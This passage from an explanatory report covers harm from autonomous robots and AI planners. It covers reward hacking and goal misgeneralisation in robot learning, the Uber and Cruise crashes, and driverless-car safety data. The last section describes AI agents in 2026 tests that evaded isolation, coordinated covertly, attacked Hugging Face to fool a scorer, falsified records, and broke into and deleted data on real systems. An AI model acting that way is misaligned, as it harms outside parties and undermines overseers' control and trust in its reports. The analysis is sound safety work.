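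Robometer had a similar weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, October 2026) took a policy that could sometimes open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further in simulation, using Robometer's scores as the reward. They then tested the resulting policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The arm opened the correct drawer more often than before (17.5% of trials, up from 10.8%), but it also opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often (24.2%, up from 8.3%). When the researchers instead based the reward on whether the simulator recorded the task as complete, success rose to 20.0% and wrong-drawer failures rose only slightly, to 10.0%. The size of the gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is uncertain (95% interval roughly 4 to 25 percentage points), but five separate training runs in simulation showed the same pattern.

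The explanation is simple. Most failed attempts barely got anywhere, so Robometer scored them low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, and Robometer scored it almost as high as a success. Training of this kind typically keeps the new policy close to the old one by maximising

E[r] − β KL(π, π₀)

where r is the score for a whole attempt, π₀ is the policy before training, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from it, and β determines how much that distance costs. The solution gives each attempt τ a probability proportional to π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β), so an attempt with a higher score becomes more likely relative to the others. When training is gentle (a large β), any type of outcome whose average score is above the overall average becomes more common. In the drawer task the overall average was 0.32, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Both therefore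 increased at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing.

Opening the wrong drawer is harmless in a laboratory, but it would matter more if the drawers held different patients' medicines. These policies also performed far too poorly to be sold.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstrations, using simple video games. In one, CoinRun, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the software still avoided the obstacles but usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

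Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the training reward R, from the behavioural objective R′, which is the reward the software appears to maximise. In CoinRun, R′ was something like "move right". Goal misgeneralisation occurs when conditions change and the software still acts capably but earns little R because it is pursuing R′. When the objective is misspecified, the software instead earns a high reward while doing something people dislike, as the hospital robot does.

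This can happen only if training is varied enough to produce general skill and contains a proxy, something that accompanies the reward during training but not afterwards. It can be hard to guess which proxy the software will learn. In another game, the researchers trained it to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

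*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) reports the closest parallel on a physical robot. The researchers trained a two-armed robot to place a cup on the left or the right, as instructed. The demonstrations for the left showed a purple cup with a blue towel in the background, and those for the right showed a green cup and no towel. One vision-language-action model succeeded in every test that kept these pairings. When the researchers swapped them, it never followed the instruction and always attempted the task that matched the cup and background. The researchers built in the misleading pattern deliberately and trained only one copy of the model for each condition, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

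The same failure can arise by accident. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but from different laboratories, whose recordings looked different. The policies had apparently learned to identify the task from the look of the scene.

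Xing and colleagues also explain why large collections of recordings don't automatically prevent this. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the instruction, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera's position. The researchers measure the link between them on a scale from 0 (neither reveals anything about the other) to 1 (each determines the other). If two laboratories contribute equally and have no instructions or camera positions in common, the link is

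4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of u and v within the two laboratories, measured as entropy in bits. If each laboratory records one task from one position, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera's position reveals the task perfectly. If each uses eight tasks and eight positions equally often, each of the four sources of variety contributes 3 bits. C is then 12 and the link falls to 0.25. More variety within each laboratory weakens the misleading pattern, but it disappears only if the laboratories' recordings overlap.

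The robots in these experiments learned by imitation and had no reward, so roboticists usually call the problem shortcut learning. It is debatable whether such robots pursue goals at all. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that a model may be blending memorised movements that it associates with certain images. Either way, the person who asked for the spoon doesn't get it, but the difference affects how much harm could follow. A robot that replays a memorised movement will probably fail if something blocks its path, whereas one that competently pursues a wrong goal will find a way round. Langosco and colleagues argue for this reason that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, which causes only accidents. In the evidence so far, robots choose wrongly between familiar tasks, but none overcomes obstacles to reach a goal that nobody intended.

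### Missing context

Sometimes the right action depends on a fact that the robot's software does not take into account. In Barez's example, a robot can safely pour from a kettle into a mug but not over a hand. He contrasts such cases with chatbots, which should refuse to write a bomb recipe no matter who asks. Developers can't protect people by banning certain robot movements in the same way, because a movement such as pouring is usually what the user wants.

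The context can be missing because the kettle blocks the camera's view of what is under the spout. The robot's information x is then the same whether a hand or a mug is there, and since the policy's output depends only on x, the robot makes the same movement in both cases. Adjusting the weights can't fix this. The robot needs another sensor, or it needs to stop whenever it can't see where the water will land.

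The robot may also pour even when its camera has a clear view of the hand. People who demonstrate pouring don't pour boiling water on anyone, so the recordings the robot learns from may contain no example of stopping because a hand is in the way. A reward for filling the mug wouldn't help either if it isn't reduced when someone is scalded.

Checking the user's words does little to prevent such accidents. Feng and colleagues point out that a harmlessly worded instruction can still produce a dangerous movement, because text filters do not compare the movement with the robot's surroundings. They recommend also checking each proposed action against physical constraints.

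### Whether testing removes these failures

One could object that these are all ordinary bugs, which engineers find in testing and fix before release, and a lot of evidence supports this view. Adding a few white lines fixed the problem with the deceptive gripper. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that software trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere. After Gerigk and colleagues made the visual cues less reliable in training, the robot that had never followed the instruction in the swapped tests followed it every time.

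Testing works best against misspecified objectives and reward hacking, because the bad behaviour usually appears under the same conditions as the training. A day's trial in the hospital would reveal the near-collisions if someone counted them. But developers can easily measure the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer passed both of the usual checks. Success rose during training, and when the researchers compared a success with a failure, Robometer gave the success the higher score about 85% of the time. The many easy failures in that comparison hid a problem. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

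The researchers propose a better check, in which developers run the policy before the extra training, label the attempts, and reject the reward if wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. This takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, though in two of them the researchers made the prediction after training. They also found a repair for training in simulation. Before scoring an attempt, the software redraws the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so moving the wrong drawer earns nothing. With this repair, wrong-drawer failures on the physical arm were 10.8%.

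Automated tests can be misleading. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined failed attempts in simulation that a robot's own software had recorded as successes. Such attempts can enter the next round of training as examples to copy. A detector could identify some of them from the robot's joint readings, but it relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would miss.

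Goal misgeneralisation is much harder to find because the robot behaves correctly as long as conditions resemble its training. Gerigk and colleagues' robot would have passed any number of tests with purple cups in front of blue towels. The failure appears when that pattern breaks, which may not happen until a customer moves the camera or buys new cups. Testers can break the pattern on purpose if they think of it, but a scene with 20 two-valued features has more than a million combinations. Changing one feature at a time requires only 20 tests, though it can miss a robot that relies on several features together.

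Even a test that does break the pattern can be hard to interpret. In *CoinRun* (2023), software with the wrong goal still collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a simple baseline collected it in 55.5%, and researchers who watched the software play saw no attempt to find the coin. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that succeeded 95% of the time when told to take a red object that was on top, but often grasped the upper object regardless of the instruction.

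Testing can catch some failures caused by missing context. Developers can and should test a pouring robot with a dummy hand under the spout, but they can test only for dangers they foresee.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a system's internal measure of success is wrong, predicting the world better may only help it plan more competently for the wrong goal. Larger robot models can also take shortcuts. In one of Gerigk and colleagues' simulated tests, π0 and π0.5 followed the misleading cue in 99% and 100% of attempts. The much smaller SmolVLA never did, although it completed only 10% of the tasks.

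Even after developers find the fault, retraining the policy may not remove it and can make the robot worse at its task, so they have to test it again. When Gerigk and colleagues applied their fix to π0.5 in simulation, its success rate under familiar conditions fell from 66% to 45%, and one of the three retrained copies still followed the cue about 90% of the time.

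## Harm already caused by driverless cars and other robots

Driverless cars have a longer public record of harm than any other robot that moves freely among people. Because they also log what their sensors detect and what their software does, investigators of two well-known crashes could work out which decision caused the harm and how long a person would have had to intervene.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own experimental driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*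 (2019).

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. That was enough time to stop, but the software gave her a series of other labels and never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
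| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, although two positions a second apart would have shown that the woman was walking across the road. It then either treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would follow its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

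The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or braking very abruptly. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the crash altogether. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

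By a rough calculation, if the car had braked without that one-second delay, it might still have hit her, but much more slowly. It was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres, plus the distance it travelled before the brakes responded.

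The misclassification was a mistake in pursuit of the right goal. The braking rule was closer to a misspecified objective, since it was designed to avoid needless hard braking but not to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Nothing suggests that the software acted against known wishes, because it did what Uber had designed it to do. Uber later changed both features and told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

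The operator was a human on the loop who could have braked or steered at any time, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. People who supervise automation often stop paying attention. The software gave no warning when the one-second delay began and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

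Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This suggests that a simpler system that could not drive the car could have prevented the death, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was assessing its own product.

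### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the lights, then fled. The collision threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

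1. The taxi's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predictions for her path and the other car's were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might collide.
2. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Within a second of that collision, the software could track her only intermittently.
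3. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 metres ahead. The software ordered the car to brake and steer only at 0.25 seconds, after detecting that something was in the way. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and its left front wheel ran over her.
4. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her for some 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph.
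5. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Her body had made one wheel slip, and the software responded to the slipping as it would to a fault in the car. Otherwise the taxi might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

The taxi moved again because of a fallback manoeuvre, the action a robot is built to take when something goes wrong. Cruise's software chose between fallbacks according to which part of the car had been hit. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software relied on lidar sensors, which detected only her raised leg, to one side of the car, so it recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the taxi was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the software failed to recognise this because of an error in its map.

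Koopman and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Koopman argues that the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent acknowledges that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

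This was mainly a mistake too. Pulling out of traffic after a minor side collision is a sensible goal, but the software was wrong about what had happened. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault as a cause, so the components apparently worked as designed, but the design allowed the car to move before the person's location was known.

No human was in the loop for the impact or the dragging. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona, but nobody was watching this car continuously. The assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software should have needed their approval before moving the car again. This seems right, because a stationary car can usually wait for a human to respond.

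The commissioned report is limited because Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators Cruise had dealt with. The law scholar Smith (2024) also points out that the report describes none of General Motors' internal discussions, although the firm was working for both Cruise and General Motors. The findings about the car are still fairly credible, because many of them embarrass the company that paid for the report.

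The report also shows why outsiders can't rely on an operator's first account. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not point out the dragging. Cruise never told the media about it. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

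### How often driverless cars injure people

Two crashes are too few to show how common such harm is. The largest dataset comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
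|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are rough calculations from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. The last interval is wide because the figures imply only about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's own analysis also finds the reductions statistically significant.

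Waymo's counts come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The human rates come from police records, which Waymo weights towards the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

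Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers calls for caution because the company is assessing its own product, although journals have peer-reviewed its methods. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the result does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. The data on human drivers excludes freeways and includes hardly any driving in snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped.

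The best independent check supports the main result. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers examined 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads between 2021 and 2024 and judged that only 22% were serious enough to be reported to the police (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that serious in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

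The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have about two reportable crashes over that distance, which is too few to support a conclusion about Austin. IIHS did its own analysis but had to use Waymo's mileage data, so its study is not entirely independent.

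Insurance claims are another kind of evidence, and they don't depend on how an operator describes a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

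None of these comparisons covers Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied, and initially had an employee riding in each car. Researchers also need the number of driverless miles to calculate a crash rate, and for the years IIHS examined, they had usable mileage only from Waymo. The good results therefore apply only to Waymo's cars and can't be extended to Tesla's, which use different sensors and software.

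Driverless cars can have more crashes in total even as their crash rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US driverless cars had 9.4 incidents involving injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while the miles they drove rose about 3.3 times. The number of incidents would then have nearly doubled. The mileage is uncertain because the estimate scales up Waymo's published milestones using a guess at its market share. If those miles replaced human driving, total crashes on the road could still have fallen.

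### How a safer fleet can still make strange mistakes

Driverless cars and people crash for different reasons. Software doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, but it can lose track of a person any driver would remember. An average crash rate combines all these causes, so a large drop in common crashes can hide a small number of crashes of a new kind.

A large overall reduction in crashes can hide new kinds of crashes caused by the software. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, compared with about 183 for Waymo. Nearly half of the reduction comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, of which Waymo had 15, compared with an expected 404. If the software had also caused 20 injury crashes of a kind that human drivers never cause, Waymo's total would have risen to 203, and the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 80%.

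*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. It uses federal reports from every US operator and measures each type as a share of all crashes, so it doesn't need mileage data. Between 2021 and 2024, single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers (0.19 to 0.56 times as large, depending on the definitions). So did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them (95% interval 5 to 23), while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

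In sideswipes and several types of crash at junctions, driverless cars were also much more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary. In collisions between vehicles side by side and heading the same way, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. A stationary car is usually less dangerous than a moving one, but other drivers may not expect it to stop where it did. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were less likely to be stationary than human-driven cars (52% compared with 65%).

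Jang's study gives another reason to read injury figures carefully. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk. Jang estimates that this accounts for 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven cars' crashes injure someone. But it can't explain why Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, because pedestrians are outside the car.

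The other reason is that operators write the crash reports. Jang used an AI model to classify their descriptions. In 26 crashes, the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model detected this from the descriptions in only 7. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the operators' wording.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even with this much driving. If a type of crash has never happened in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% interval). For 271 million miles, that is one crash every 90 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace a type of crash that nobody has seen could still happen about twice a year.

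Failures that happen often enough to be noticed can lead to a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because they could drive into gates and chains. That October, NHTSA began an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By early December, when Waymo announced another recall, Austin's school district had counted at least 19 similar cases. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo said that none of the cases had caused an injury.

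Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, usually because they are impatient or not paying attention, but each driver's lapse is separate. Waymo's cars share their software, so one wrong response can recur wherever the same situation arises. In the Cruise crash, the taxi made an error that an attentive, well-meaning driver would not have made. Calling it an error "no human would make" needs care, because a few human drivers do leave injured people in the road, as the driver of the other car did that night.

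### Factories and warehouses

The evidence from workplaces is much weaker. Perlo and colleagues give no rates for the rise in industrial injuries mentioned earlier. The rise could also come from a faster pace of work or from people doing unfamiliar jobs. To tell whether robots are responsible, researchers would need to know the cause of each injury and how many hours people spent near the robots.

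Little can be concluded from a single case, such as the much-reported accident at Tesla's factory in Austin. According to the news site Infobae, witnesses said a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned down a software engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. He had been programming nearby robots, and someone had forgotten to switch off one of the three on the line. Another worker pressed the emergency stop. The official report recorded a cut to the engineer's left hand.

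The account of this incident fits a machine carrying out its usual movements with a person in the way, although headlines called it an attack. The robot was powerful, but it probably made no decision about him. Infobae adds that almost one in 21 workers at the plant suffered an injury in a single year, compared with one in 30 across the car industry. The plant's figure covers the whole site, so it doesn't show how many injuries involved robots, autonomous or otherwise.

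### The humanoid videos of 2026

Several videos of humanoid robots hitting or kicking people spread widely in 2026. In one from China, described by Infobae, a robot was dancing for an audience when it turned unexpectedly towards the front row. Its outstretched arm hit one child in the face and brushed another child's face. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, weighs 35 kilograms and sells for about $13,500.

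In another video, a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, offered his hand to a humanoid robot the shop used as an attraction. When it didn't respond, he pushed its shoulder. Seconds later, the robot moved towards him, kicking and swinging its arms, until two employees held it back. *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, also describes a demonstration in China, reported on 17 September. A humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt.

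The Saratov video looks like retaliation. But at least four explanations fit the same images:

- An employee started a prerecorded fighting routine, or the push triggered one.
- The push unbalanced the robot, and its balance software moved its legs and arms to recover.
- Someone was steering it by teleoperation.
- A learned policy or a planner chose the movements in response to the customer.

Only the last would be an autonomous decision to strike, although software also selects the robot's movements during balance recovery. Adevărul rightly points out that the recording does not show that the robot decided by itself to attack. Infobae goes further and attributes such episodes to technical faults or programming errors, not to a decision by the robot. That may well be true, but a video does not prove a fault either.

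The robot that kicked its developer finished with something like a martial-arts bow, which suggests that the routine was scripted. A dance in front of an audience is probably scripted too. If so, the child was in the path of a machine repeating a fixed sequence, much like a factory arm without a fence. The incident would show that the organisers put the audience too close, but it would be little evidence about autonomy.

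To settle the matter, investigators would need the kind of log they had in Tempe and San Francisco, showing what the sensors detected, what commands the robot received and which part of the software produced each movement. They would also need to know how many humanoids were performing in public and for how many hours. Without those figures, nobody can tell from a handful of videos whether accidents are common or just often filmed.

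### What the record supports

The Uber and Cruise crashes show that an autonomous robot's decisions can seriously injure or kill people. The Cruise crash in San Francisco met every premise set out at the start except wide deployment. Software chose to move the car, the choice was plainly against the woman's interests, nobody could intervene in time, and the car was heavy enough to do great harm.

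The same record doesn't show a robot causing harm by acting against human wishes that its software had information about. In both crashes, investigators traced the harmful movement to a wrong estimate or to a rule that engineers had written. The humanoid videos don't show what caused the robots' movements, so they can't provide that evidence either.

This absence is moderately reassuring about driverless cars, which have now driven hundreds of millions of miles. It is much less reassuring about robots that use general language models as planners, since few of them have worked among the public. Even if such a case occurred, a crash report that describes only movements might not reveal it.

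## Unauthorised actions by the AI models now used to plan for robots

The clearest recent cases of AI systems exceeding their instructions involve software rather than robots. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during tests. General-purpose models now plan for robots too, and two of the models in these incidents have also controlled robots in research.

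### Which models plan for robots

Google DeepMind sells a robot planner built on a general-purpose model, and developers can use it over the internet. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the company trained the planner on that model's data plus examples of reasoning about physical tasks. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) demonstrates it with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, which fetches a snack on request.

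The vision-language-action models that turn the planner's steps into movements are less widely available. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that only early-access partners can use them. Google DeepMind also forbids customers to use its robotics models in healthcare, transport or any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Yet *Gemini Robotics 2*, its product page for the whole model family, recommends the models for instructing robots in hazardous environments. The two statements are compatible if the robot works where there are no people, but a customer could easily miss that distinction.

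OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have controlled robots mainly in research. GPT-5.6 Sol moved a real two-armed robot in tabletop tests by Leet and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the robot dog in Ilie and colleagues' Project Fetch. Both models were involved in the incidents of 2026. Google's models were not involved, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about Google's planner.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

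An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and use security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got round both restrictions, then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

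OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

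The unauthorised actions began with tasks that had no permitted solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to break in the required way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

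The agents' written reasoning shows that they did not simply misunderstand the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then cites the goal as a reason to continue.

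OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident. The agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced it. The robot arm learned to open the wrong drawer through the same process, although the agents' methods were far more elaborate.

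The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation for it depends on OpenAI's own analysis. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may make the agents look better intentioned or more coordinated than they were.

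### The Claude incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases, and the company later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a partner company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

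Anthropic's later assessment of the four cases describes quite different behaviour:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.
- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
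- An internal research model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised that its target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the systems were simulated. It then tested this explanation by editing the evidence and rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

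Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. These faults were more severe in some models than in others. When Anthropic added hints that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Newer models still behave this way, but less often. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before each harmful action, the two newer models correctly wrote that their environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on a real system. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

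### Goals of their own, zeal or badly built tests

In some cases, the OpenAI agents appeared to pursue new goals. Some stopped working on their own tasks and instead obtained access and information that might be useful to the group. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help other agents cheat. When one agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

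Even so, the group's main aim was to pass the test OpenAI had set. Agents also falsified parts of their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

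This suggests excessive zeal for the assigned task, which is how Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) interprets both companies' incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But zeal can be a serious fault. OpenAI told the agents to use only one specified flaw in each target, and the agents made great efforts to get round that limit. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment would cover the attack, even though the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set.

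Badly built tests also contributed. OpenAI set tasks that had no permitted solution, and Anthropic did not specify in its instructions which systems the models could attack. Both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on the company's released products would have detected the incident. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

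AI models can also take unauthorised actions without a fault in their environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

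Most of what the models did therefore came from eagerness to finish their tasks, and faults in the tests made it possible. The incidents should be taken seriously for robots partly because workplaces and homes have some of the same faults. A robot's job may turn out to be impossible, and people rarely list everything it must leave alone.

### What carries over to a robot

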